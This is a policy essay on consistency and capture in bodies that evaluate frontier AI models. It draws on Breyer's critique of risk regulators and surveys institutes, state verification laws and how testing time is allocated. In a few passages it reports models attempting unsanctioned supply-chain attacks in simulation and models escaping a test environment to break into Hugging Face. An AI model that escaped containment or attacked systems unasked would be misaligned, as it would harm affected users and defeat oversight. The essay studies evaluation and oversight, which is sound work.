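# Consistency and capture in bodies that evaluate frontier AI models

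## The three failures of risk agencies and the bodies that test frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of these models, and since 2023 governments have set up institutes to test them. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. It might test whether a model can break into a defended computer network, or whether it helps a user who asks how to make a nerve agent. An evaluation body is any public or private organisation outside the developer that evaluates models and reports a finding. Britain founded its institute in November 2023, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries with similar organisations.

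The findings matter because they inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. An evaluator who misses a dangerous ability may leave millions of users with access to it, while a false alarm may keep a useful tool from hospitals or network defenders. Agencies that regulate chemicals, aircraft and toxic waste have faced both errors for decades, and scholars have written extensively about how they go wrong. One of the best-known accounts is *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) by Stephen Breyer, who was then a federal appeals judge and joined the US Supreme Court in 1994.

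### Breyer's diagnosis

Breyer wrote about how the United States regulates small risks to health and safety. He thought the regulators were intelligent and well-meaning, but that their decisions made little sense when compared with one another.

Breyer used "tunnel vision" to describe an agency's habit of pursuing its own goal past the point where effort elsewhere would prevent more harm. His example is the clean-up of a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire. Before the last stage of the work, a child could have eaten dirt from the site on 70 days a year without harm, and spending a further $9.3 million raised that to 245 days (Zubler 1994, reviewing *Breaking the Vicious Circle*). But the site was a swamp where no children ate dirt or were likely to, and all the parties accepted that most of the volatile chemicals would evaporate by 2000 without further work. The mistake is hard to see from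 inside the agency because the extra work did reduce the calculated risk.

Christopher DeMuth, who later served in the Reagan administration, had described the same habit in general terms in 1980. In his account, regulators fear a conspicuous disaster in the area they regulate, so they demand a 95 per cent reduction in a risk where a 90 per cent reduction would cost half as much. Each of the last five percentage points then costs, on average, eighteen times as much as each of the first ninety.

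Breyer's second complaint, "random agenda selection", concerns which risks an agency takes up. He relied on a 1990 study by the Science Advisory Board of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which compared the public's ranking of risks with that of experts. The public ranked industrial pollution of waterways near the top and cared little about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses. The EPA's experts reversed the order. People can see river pollution and read about it in the newspapers, while radon has no colour or smell. Breyer complained that the federal government had no detailed list of health and safety risks in order of priority, so that publicity and politics determined which risks agencies took up.

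Breyer shows inconsistency by comparing what different programmes spend to save a life. By his figures, a Federal Aviation Administration rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 for each life saved, and an EPA rule on hazardous waste disposal cost $4.2 billion, which would have saved about 42,000 lives at the cabin rule's rate. Agencies also overlooked the risks that their own rules created. Breyer cites restrictions on sewage disposal that would save one life every five years but push operators towards incineration, which would cause two additional cancer deaths a year, or ten for each life saved.

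Inconsistency means treating cases differently when they are alike in every respect the rules count as relevant, so a spread in cost does not prove it by itself. Zubler similarly argues that an economist has no reason to expect a single price for every life, because people ask for more money to accept a large risk than a small one and may feel differently about different kinds of risk. He reads Breyer as claiming only that the gaps are too wide for any such reason to explain.

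Breyer blamed the failures on three causes that reinforce one another. He thought ordinary people judge risks badly because they overrate vivid or widely reported ones, and he saw little hope that better communication would change this. Congress answers to the public, so it demands strong action, but it has no good way to write detailed scientific standards into statutes, and its commands are uneven. The agencies must then act on inconclusive science. Toxicologists cannot expose people to a chemical for decades to learn whether it is safe, so they extrapolate from animals and short trials, using assumptions they cannot prove. The choice of assumptions looks arbitrary to outsiders, so interest groups can claim with some plausibility that the standard is too weak. Public worry then grows, Congress presses harder, and the agencies overreach further to avoid bad publicity.

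Breyer proposed a small, insulated group of career officials with authority across agencies. Zubler accepted most of his diagnosis but thought him too gloomy about the public, because evidence from workplaces suggests that workers judge the risks of their own jobs fairly accurately. If that is right, the first part of the circle is weaker for hazards people live with and can learn about than for remote or new ones. Frontier AI seems closer to the remote or new kind, at least for now. The technical uncertainty applies more clearly to frontier AI, because testers have to infer from simulations what a model will do in the world.

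### How far the figures hold

Breyer's figures for the cost per life saved are part of a series of tables that began in the 1980s with John Morrall, an economist at the White House Office of Management and Budget. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling made the best-known attack on these tables in her 1998 article *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions*. The article begins with the range in Morrall's table, from $100,000 to $72 billion per life saved, and the table's influence on people who had never looked into how he made it.

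One of her objections is that the table mixes rules in force with rules that agencies only proposed, or considered and rejected. Rules that never took effect imposed no costs. Even among the ten cheapest entries in a copy of *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*, two are listed as proposals, one on oil and gas wells and one on underground construction. The same copy lists the cabin-fire rule at $200,000 in 1984 dollars, twice the figure that Zubler takes from Breyer. That difference is trivial next to $4.2 billion, but it is a reason for caution about relying on any single entry.

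Her deeper objection is to Morrall's own adjustments. For a number of rules he replaced the agency's estimate of the risk with a lower one, which reduced the estimated number of lives saved and so raised the cost of each. He also discounted future lives, counting a death prevented decades from now as less than a death prevented today. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a life saved in 30 years counts as 1/1.1³⁰, or about 0.06 of a life, which raises the cost per life about seventeenfold. Discounting therefore greatly raises the cost per life of rules against carcinogens and other causes of slow disease, but not of seat-belt rules, which save people at once. Heinzerling found that many of the most notorious figures fell greatly once she removed these adjustments. She added that the table leaves out benefits other than lives saved, such as preventing non-fatal illnesses and damage to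 nature.

Defenders of discounting reply that if an agency discounts future costs but not future lives, postponing a life-saving programme by another year always looks better, which is absurd. This is a serious argument, and neither side is obviously right. A good part of the spread between safety rules and cancer rules therefore reflects a choice about discounting, and a reader who sees only the final column cannot tell how much.

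Heinzerling made a related criticism of a second body of evidence, Tammy Tengs and John Graham's work on the cost of several hundred ways of saving lives. Graham used those data to accuse federal regulation of the "statistical murder" of 60,000 Americans a year. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions*, Heinzerling argues that the data do not show this.

Breyer was right that inconsistency exists, though his most famous numbers probably exaggerate it. The New Hampshire dump and the rankings of radon and river pollution don't depend on Morrall's table. Independent evidence of inconsistency comes from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, which asked officials what value they put on a life when they weighed a rule. ACUS's *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988) reports some convergence on $1–2 million, but EPA staff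 had used figures from $400,000 to $7 million. That factor of about seventeen inside one agency is far smaller than 42,000, but it is still hard to defend unless the rules differed in some way that justified it.

### Why capture is a separate failure

Breyer's three failures do not include capture, in which those an oversight body oversees cause a lasting shift in its decisions away from the public interest and towards their own. Breyer had little reason to dwell on capture, since the regulators he described mostly erred by making industry spend too much for too little gain in safety, and a captured agency would normally be too lenient.

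An agency can be inconsistent without being captured. Suppose two honest teams test the same model's ability to break into computers. One uses a good harness (the software, tools and settings through which a model runs in a test) and the other uses a poor one. They get different scores and reach different verdicts, though no company has influenced either team. More troublingly, an agency can be consistent because it is captured. Suppose developers persuade an evaluation body to adopt a threshold (the level of measured capability or risk at which a rule requires a different decision) so high that no model they plan to sell will reach it. If the body then applies that threshold to every model in the same way, an auditor who compared its decisions with each other would find nothing wrong.

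The two failures need different evidence. Inconsistency can be shown by comparing decisions on similar cases. Showing capture is much harder, because it takes an independent idea of what the right decision would have been and a reason to think that the companies caused the departure from it. Fixing inconsistency may even make capture easier, since fixed rules make decisions more alike but also give a company a single target to lobby. Consumer advocates around Ralph Nader had a similar worry about Breyer's expert group. They distrusted health and safety decisions that officials would make out of public view.

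Political control is a separate failure, in which elected officials or their appointees direct a body's findings, staff or publications. If a minister suppresses a finding to please a company, that may also be capture. Suppressing it for diplomatic reasons or party advantage is not capture, but the public still loses the finding.

### One evaluation, from access to decision

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient case to follow because both a government institute and a private firm published findings about it.

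Outsiders can test a closed model only if its developer gives them access, because the model stays on the developer's servers. The two sides have to agree on which version the testers get, how long they can use it, and who may see the results. Testers need no such agreement for open-weight models, because the developers publish the files that make up the model and anyone can download them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has assessed Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

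Testers can also have different degrees of access to a model. When a model refuses to write an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system, testers get some evidence about its safeguards but very little about its skill. To measure its skill, they want a version without the refusals or the filters around the model. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, states that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers need a separate test to find out whether an attacker could remove or evade the public version's safeguards.

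The testers then choose tasks and build a harness. For Astra, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set up simulations in which the model was given a job and had the opportunity to carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will later install. The simulations tested behaviour more than ability, because the testers wanted to know what the model would do without being asked to attack.

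A model may act differently each time it attempts the same task, so one run is weak evidence. Testers repeat the task and report a rate, which has a margin of error. With *n* independent runs and a true rate *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For a rate of 30 per cent, 100 runs give a 95 per cent interval of roughly 21 to 39 per cent, and 1,000 runs narrow it to about 27 to 33. Runs take computing time, and UK AISI has released a tool that keeps testing where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is already precise or stable enough. The formula accounts only for chance, not for errors caused by a bad harness or by a task that the model recognises as a test.

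On 28 September, the AI Security Institute reported that Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models. This is evidence that Astra is more prone to the behaviour in such simulations, but it does not reliably show how often an ordinary customer would encounter it.

Irregular, a private security firm, measured what a model could do. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model found an unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database system and built a working exploit that let an attacker with network access run code on the server. Irregular reported its discoveries to the parties concerned but did not publish the technical details, since some of the flaws may still be open. This secrecy is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from fully checking the work.

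The final step, the decision to release Astra, was OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated the day of release, says that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety policy, and that OpenAI had strengthened its protections in response. OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged that the model had crossed it, and judged that the safeguards were enough. UK AISI published its finding 25 days after the release, too late for the publication to have influenced it. Developers may receive results privately well before publication, and sometimes those results lead to repairs. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 lists several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found.

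Evaluation bodies differ most from the agencies that Breyer studied in their power to turn findings into decisions. Unlike the EPA, which could order a clean-up, most organisations that test frontier models cannot order anything.

### Who tests, and with what powers

**Private evaluators.** METR, a non-profit research group in California, and Irregular are among the better-known examples. They have no public power to compel anyone, so they have to ask developers for access. A contract may bind a developer to agreed terms, but the developer can refuse to sign one. The developer is usually the first to act on the findings, and governments, customers and journalists may use what becomes public. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, has argued that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and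 security clearances to replace government reviews. Some private evaluators may gain a stronger legal position from laws that create independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies with a government licence or designation to check AI systems against stated criteria.

CAISI, the American institute, is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks. It is also charged with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary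 regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, an unusual duty for a safety tester. It had completed more than 40 evaluations when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

None of this gives CAISI a right to see a model, and neither does President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), not CAISI, decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of cyber capability. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists possible gaps: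 major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks.

The federal government as a whole has stronger powers than CAISI. According to the same Congressional Research Service paper, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and that CAISI, which seems to have tested one of them days earlier, had little influence on the outcome. Neither federal officials nor the companies have a legal duty to heed CAISI's findings.

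CAISI is also small. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year and reports that it has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. NIST has, however, issued at least one guidance document under the new name, on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. On 10 November, Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would make review before release compulsory but would assign it to the NSA. Developers would have to hand over covered models for 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, and would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. They could deploy the models if the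 government missed its deadline. The bill is in committee.

**UK AISI.** The British institute has far more money than CAISI (almost six times as much according to Transformer, about eight times according to the Associated Press), but it likewise has no compulsory powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it depends on the goodwill of the leading developers. It may request a model before release, and under voluntary agreements it often gets one. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the government confirmed in October 2026 that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The same article shows that this arrangement is fragile. A month earlier, the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete, and the institute had written that no organisation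 outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

Two groups can act on what UK AISI finds. Developers may fix a flaw or delay a release, and ministers may use the findings to make policy. The institute can reach ministers directly. Its directors wrote to the prime minister on 30 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and he discussed the growing risks with a parliamentary committee the same day. But according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's expertise, without announcing a duty to accept it.

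A House of Commons committee heard that AI companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the committee's plan, which is still only a recommendation. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and UK AISI would supply technical evidence. A statutory regulator, separate from UK AISI, would have the power to require independent verification, pause dangerous training, and delay or prohibit deployment.

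**The EU AI Office.** The AI Office is part of the European Commission, and it is the only one of these bodies with a legal power to demand. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, sets out the powers by article of the Act:

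- Under Article 91 the Commission may require documents and information from a provider.
- Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model itself and to obtain the access it needs for that.
- Article 93 allows it to order corrective measures, which in extreme cases can mean restricting a model, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it.
- Article 101 covers fines, which can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the same two figures.

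The same institution can therefore demand access, make a finding and act on it. But national authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, including many in particular deployment domains (the settings in which a model is used, each with its own users, tools and harms). Gao notes that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact.

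The AI Office used its new authority within a month, though sources disagree on the details. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August and calls such requests legally binding. One set dealt with safety, security and independent external evaluation, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, dates the first requests to 24 August and reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". The title matters because EU law often distinguishes a simple request, which the recipient may decline to answer, from a request by formal decision, which carries a penalty for not answering. Mondaq describes that distinction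 for some AI systems under the Act but treats requests to model providers as binding. The Commission can compel information, but it remains unclear whether it did so in August.

The Commission is further from using its power to run its own tests. *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026), drawing on the German technology site Heise, reports that the Commission is still building secure environments for examining the most advanced models and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers were about to take effect. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident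 from a company blog post.

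## Narrow focus: which risks and uses are tested

An evaluation body can be too narrow in which harms it looks for or in the settings where it looks for them. It can devote too many of its resources to one risk, which Breyer called tunnel vision. It can also test a model by itself when the harm depends on who uses the model, what tools and records they connect to it, and whether anyone checks the output.

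If testers work for a year on whether a model could help to make a pathogen, and never check it for errors in drug doses, they have probably put too much effort into one risk. If they do test doses, but with tidy questions from a medical exam, they have chosen the right risk but will learn little about how the model performs in a hospital that connects it to patient records full of abbreviations and missing weights.

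An evaluation body that spends too much on one risk can move its own staff to another. But to test a model in use at a hospital, it needs the hospital's logs, complaints and incident records. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, call this "downstream" information and observe that often nobody collects it.

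### What the laws cover

Several American legislatures have written rules for IVOs or AI auditors. Kalkar and colleagues classify these rules by the risks they name and by whether they address a model or a complete system. The state laws differ from that classification in several places.

| Law or proposal | Risks named | What the check attaches to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk only | The developer's compliance with its duties under the act | Signed 6 July 2026; yearly audits from 2028 |
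| California SB 813 | None | An AI system or model | Signed 9 September 2026; state criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | None of its own; depends on other state laws | Internal controls, processes or systems for an AI system or model | Enacted 9 September 2026; auditors must register from 2029 |
| Connecticut pilot (HB 5222) | Personal injury, property damage, data privacy harms and "other harms" | AI models, with reassessment when their use changes | Enacted May 2026; starts 1 October 2027, ends 31 March 2031 |
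| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Catastrophic risk | Models, according to Kalkar and colleagues | Bill introduced July 2026; not law as of October |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Catastrophic risk | Models, according to Kalkar and colleagues | Discussion draft of June 2026 |

The most exact definition of risk is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is SB 315 in its final form. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

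- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a model misreads doses and seriously injures 2,000 patients, one at a time, in 200 hospitals. That is forty times the Illinois act's threshold for injuries, but the injuries would probably not count under the act, because they did not come from a single incident and the model did nothing on the act's list.

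Kalkar and colleagues classify the Illinois audit as an audit of the model, which I think is misleading because the act requires the auditor to examine the company. From 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire a third party each year to check whether it has met its duties, chiefly to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The auditor reports on compliance, deviations and internal controls but does not have to test any model. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) likewise describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards, and adds that New York dropped a similar requirement from its law. An Illinois auditor could therefore approve a developer that had faithfully carried out a poor set of tests. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures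 Act* (2026) confirms that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before many of the duties begin. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois’s New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the act does not target most businesses that adapt AI tools for their own use.

California's SB 813 is much broader, though it compels less. It became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), refers to an "AI system or model" throughout and gives no priority to models, although Kalkar and colleagues class the law as primarily about them. The state's Government Operations Agency must consider whether an applicant can assess a system or model "in operation", which leaves room for testing in hospitals or schools. But the law names no risks, and it expressly leaves developers and deployers free not to hire an IVO.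 An earlier version would have created a commission to publish standards for these assessments, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Without such standards, the market will largely determine which risks IVOs examine. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, quotes the bill's sponsor on "real threats to humanity", which suggests that he had the gravest risks in mind.

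The companion law has no list of risks either. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a "covered AI audit" assesses controls, processes or systems that are necessary for compliance with state law, so what it covers depends on California's other statutes. The auditor must describe the audit's scope, anything within it that was not assessed, and any material gaps in evidence or access. These details help readers judge where a finding holds, but the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company under audit.

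Connecticut has gone furthest towards testing in context. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) refers to AI models, where Kalkar and colleagues write "system", and it lets each applicant describe the harms it will check for and propose an acceptable level of risk, metrics and targets. The state has a say because it approves the organisations, up to five of them, but the applicants propose the standards. Five private bodies could each choose a different list of harms, and a harm that none of them chose would go unchecked.

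The pilot's rule on changed use is more promising. An organisation must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change, including a change in its deployment context or intended use, according to the Connecticut legislature's research office (OLR, 2026). In a private lawsuit, a company can use its verification as evidence only for harms within the approved scope. For example, a company verified for data privacy could not use that verification in a suit over a physical injury.

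Congress is considering an approach closer to Illinois's. Kalkar and colleagues report that the FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department. The Great American AI Act would also provide for audits twice a year, by IVOs licensed by CAISI, and would override some state laws on AI governance. If those laws included Connecticut's pilot, the Act would replace a broad mandate with a narrow one, though a discussion draft is weak evidence of what Congress will do. Kalkar and colleagues also report that Anthropic has proposed a bill to Congress that would allow government action only when an evaluation finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

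The enacted and proposed laws that require developers to submit to a check are those about catastrophic risks. Where legislators have considered everyday harms, they have made verification voluntary or left the duty to other statutes.

None of this proves that too much is spent on catastrophic risk. Cyber testing of frontier models does not yet seem to have reached the point where more work brings little benefit, as the last stage of Breyer's New Hampshire clean-up did, because Irregular was still finding unknown flaws in widely used software when it tested Astra. There is stronger evidence for the other complaint, that the law directs attention to developers and their models and away from the places where people use them.

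### Carrying a finding into a new setting

Kalkar and colleagues want every finding to have a stated boundary. The record would give the model's version, its permitted uses, its users, the data and tools connected to it, the decisions left to humans, and anything the evaluators excluded. A finding should not transfer automatically to another workflow, customer base, jurisdiction or group of users, because risk and performance can change with each of these. A new version of the model would need a new review. In their example, one model drafts emails and screens job applicants, and only the screening may warrant an IVO.

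A model's error rate can differ between settings even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to 1 per cent of routine medical questions and 20 per cent of rare ones. In a general clinic where 5 per cent of questions are rare, its overall error rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20, or about 2 per cent. In a specialist hospital where half the questions are rare, the rate is 10.5 per cent. An evaluator who tested the model in the clinic and accurately reported a 2 per cent error rate would still mislead the hospital.

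But the word "automatically" matters in their proposal. If the evaluator had reported the two error rates separately, the hospital could have calculated its own figure from its mix of patients with little effort. The patient mix would count as new evidence about the hospital, but using it takes far less work than a new evaluation. The hospital would need new tests if its setting changed the error rates themselves, for instance because its records were messier. It would also need them to learn how many errors reach patients, since busy staff may stop checking the answers.

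Evidence that a model is dangerous also transfers to other settings better than evidence that it is safe. Irregular saw Astra build a working exploit, and the same version with similar tools can presumably do so for a bank or a school as well. If Astra had failed, that would have been much weaker evidence about other settings, since a better harness might have brought the ability out. A strict ban on applying results to other settings would discard warnings along with false reassurance. I would therefore ask for more evidence to carry over a claim that a model is safe than a claim that it is dangerous.

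All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two of them organise a forum that develops tests of AI in real-world use. A rule requiring new evidence in each deployment domain would create work for organisations like theirs. That is a reason for some caution about their view of how much testing is needed, though it doesn't make their argument wrong, and the clinic example holds whoever presents it.

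### The case for a narrow mandate

Catastrophic harms are different in kind because nobody can undo them. A hospital that finds a dosing tool unreliable can switch it off, compensate the patients and buy a better one, and other hospitals can learn from the mistake. This doesn't make up for the harm already done, but it stops the damage. A pathogen that spreads between people keeps spreading after the developer withdraws the model, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. If society can learn from small failures but can't risk learning from very large ones, it makes sense to use scarce pre-release testing time on the very large ones.

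For deliberate misuse, the model may also be the right thing to test. Someone who wants help with a weapon will look for the least protected route to the model, and won't care whether a hospital or a school operates it. A good test of the underlying ability provides a warning that applies to every deployment domain, whereas a test of a hospital's dosing tool mainly helps hospitals.

Qualified evaluators are also scarce, as Kalkar and colleagues themselves say. They put the average gap between a leading laboratory's releases at about two months. If five developers each released six models a year, and each model had to be checked in 20 deployment domains, that would require 600 evaluations a year. CAISI has reported about 40 in total. A single investigation can also be expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* puts METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in at about $400,000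 in computing credits alone.

The last argument is that other regulators already cover the rest. Medicine and finance have agencies with legal powers, experienced staff and long records of past failures in their fields, and an AI institute that tried to judge cancer software would duplicate their work and probably do it worse. Kalkar and colleagues concede that compliance with existing sector rules can sometimes be enough, and they want legislators to consider how well existing oversight can assess a system before requiring an IVO. So the disagreement is mostly about how much the sector regulators cover.

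### How far the FDA reaches

Medicine is a fair test because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is among the world's strongest sector regulators. Its practices are also close to what Kalkar and colleagues recommend. They cite its guidance on pharmaceutical testing, in which the agency asks for data showing that an analytical procedure suits its intended purpose. The FDA similarly approves a drug for specific conditions, and a company generally has to supply new evidence to market it for another condition.

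American law defines a medical device largely by the use that its maker intends, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. This works well for some products built on general-purpose models and badly for others. Consider three uses of the same model:

- A company builds software on the model and sells it to detect strokes on brain scans. The company has declared a medical purpose, so the software is a device and the FDA can demand evidence that it works.
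- A hospital uses the model to suggest treatments to its doctors. In 2016, Congress excluded some software of this type from the definition of a device, on conditions that include the doctor's ability to review the basis for a recommendation independently. It is hard to say whether a language model meets that condition, since the reasons it gives may not be what produced the answer.
- A patient asks the developer's public chatbot about chest pain. The developer sells a general assistant and makes no medical claim, so the chatbot generally falls outside the definition, even if its answer is the same one that a regulated product would have given.

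The FDA's approach therefore addresses the argument for broader AI testing in the stroke example, but largely not in the chatbot example, because millions of people can ask a general assistant medical questions without anyone declaring a medical purpose for it. The drug rules have a similar gap, since American doctors may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for a condition that the FDA never reviewed. But a trained doctor makes that choice and is accountable for it, while a patient using a chatbot may have no professional involved.

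Even the stroke software has a weak point, because the company that built it may not know what changed when the developer updates the underlying model. Kalkar and colleagues find that companies that adopt AI rarely have "upstream" information, such as training methods and pre-release results. They want legislators to make developers share it with the IVOs that evaluate finished products. They point to Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, which already requires developers of general-purpose models to inform the companies that build on them.

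Finance might be different, because bank supervisors oversee the institution that uses a model and can ask about any use inside the bank, whatever the developer intended. They can do much less about a customer who takes investment advice from a public chatbot.

Under one reasonable division of work, frontier evaluators would test abilities that matter everywhere, such as cyberattack, and report the model version, harness and limits with each finding they pass on. Sector regulators would judge products with a declared purpose. Nobody would yet be responsible for evaluating general use without a declared purpose, and a broader mandate for evaluation bodies seems most justified there.

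### Dividing 100 weeks of testing

An example with invented numbers shows why the choice matters. Suppose an evaluation body has 100 weeks of testing time to divide between cyber defence and hospitals. In each domain, *t* weeks of testing avert *V*(1 − e^(−0.05*t*)) units of harm, where *V* is the total that unlimited testing could avert. Each week averts about 5 per cent of the avertable harm that remains, so early weeks avert far more than later ones. Let *V* be 100 for cyber defence and 40 for hospitals.

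If the body spends all 100 weeks on cyber defence, it averts 100(1 − e^(−5)), or 99.3. But the last week averts only about 0.03, while a first week in hospitals would avert almost 2.

The best division makes the marginal return equal in both domains. One more week of testing averts harm at the rate 0.05*V*e^(−0.05*t*), so the condition is

100e^(−0.05*t*₁) = 40e^(−0.05*t*₂), with *t*₁ + *t*₂ = 100,

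where *t*₁ is the time for cyber defence and *t*₂ the time for hospitals. Taking logarithms gives *t*₁ − *t*₂ = ln(2.5)/0.05, or about 18.3 weeks. The body should therefore spend about 59 weeks on cyber defence and 41 on hospitals, which averts 129.6 in total. That is 30 per cent more than the narrow plan achieves with the same staff. An even split, with 50 weeks each, would avert 128.5, so the body doesn't need to find the exact optimum. It mainly needs to avoid the extreme.

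Changing *V* can add irreversibility to the example. Suppose hospitals would catch half of their avoidable harm by monitoring incidents after release, so that testing before release could avert only 20 there. The best division becomes 66 weeks and 34 weeks. The shift is in the direction implied by the argument from irreversibility, but with these numbers it is only seven weeks.

The conclusion is much less secure if nobody knows *V* for cyber defence. If the probabilities are known, uncertainty about *V* doesn't change the best division, because the harm averted is proportional to *V* and only the average matters. A 1 per cent chance that *V* is 10,000, and a 99 per cent chance that it is zero, gives the same average of 100 and the same 59 weeks. But experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the probability of an event that has never happened. If the chance is 10 per cent, the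 average is 1,000 and the best division is 82 weeks and 18.

When no probability is credible, the body can at least compare how much each plan would lose against the best plan for each possible value. Keep hospitals at 40 and let *V* for cyber defence be 10, 100 or 10,000:

| Weeks on cyber defence / hospitals | Loss if *V* = 10 | Loss if *V* = 100 | Loss if *V* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 36.8 | 30.3 | 0 |
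| 59 / 41 | 2.4 | 0 | 421 |
| 91 / 9 | 22.3 | 16.2 | 23.8 |

The balanced plan does very well in the first two cases and very badly in the third. Spending everything on cyber defence is best only if its *V* is at least 5,937, about 148 times the figure for hospitals. By this arithmetic, someone who believes the risks are that large is not being too narrow in neglecting hospitals.

The 91-week plan roughly minimises the largest loss in the table and leaves nine weeks for hospitals. I find this a fairly attractive compromise, but it depends on the highest value in the range. If that value is 100,000, the same method leaves only about one week for hospitals. No formula can determine how bad the worst case might be, and a body can justify any degree of narrowness by picking a large enough number.

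The example also assumes that testing works equally fast in both domains. If evaluators have only crude tests for the most serious risks, the returns on cyber defence rise more slowly at first but last longer, so the best division could shift toward either domain. The example also ignores what testers learn about *V* itself. After a few weeks in hospitals, they might find that the harm there is much larger than 40.

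## Arbitrary selection: which models are tested, when and by whom

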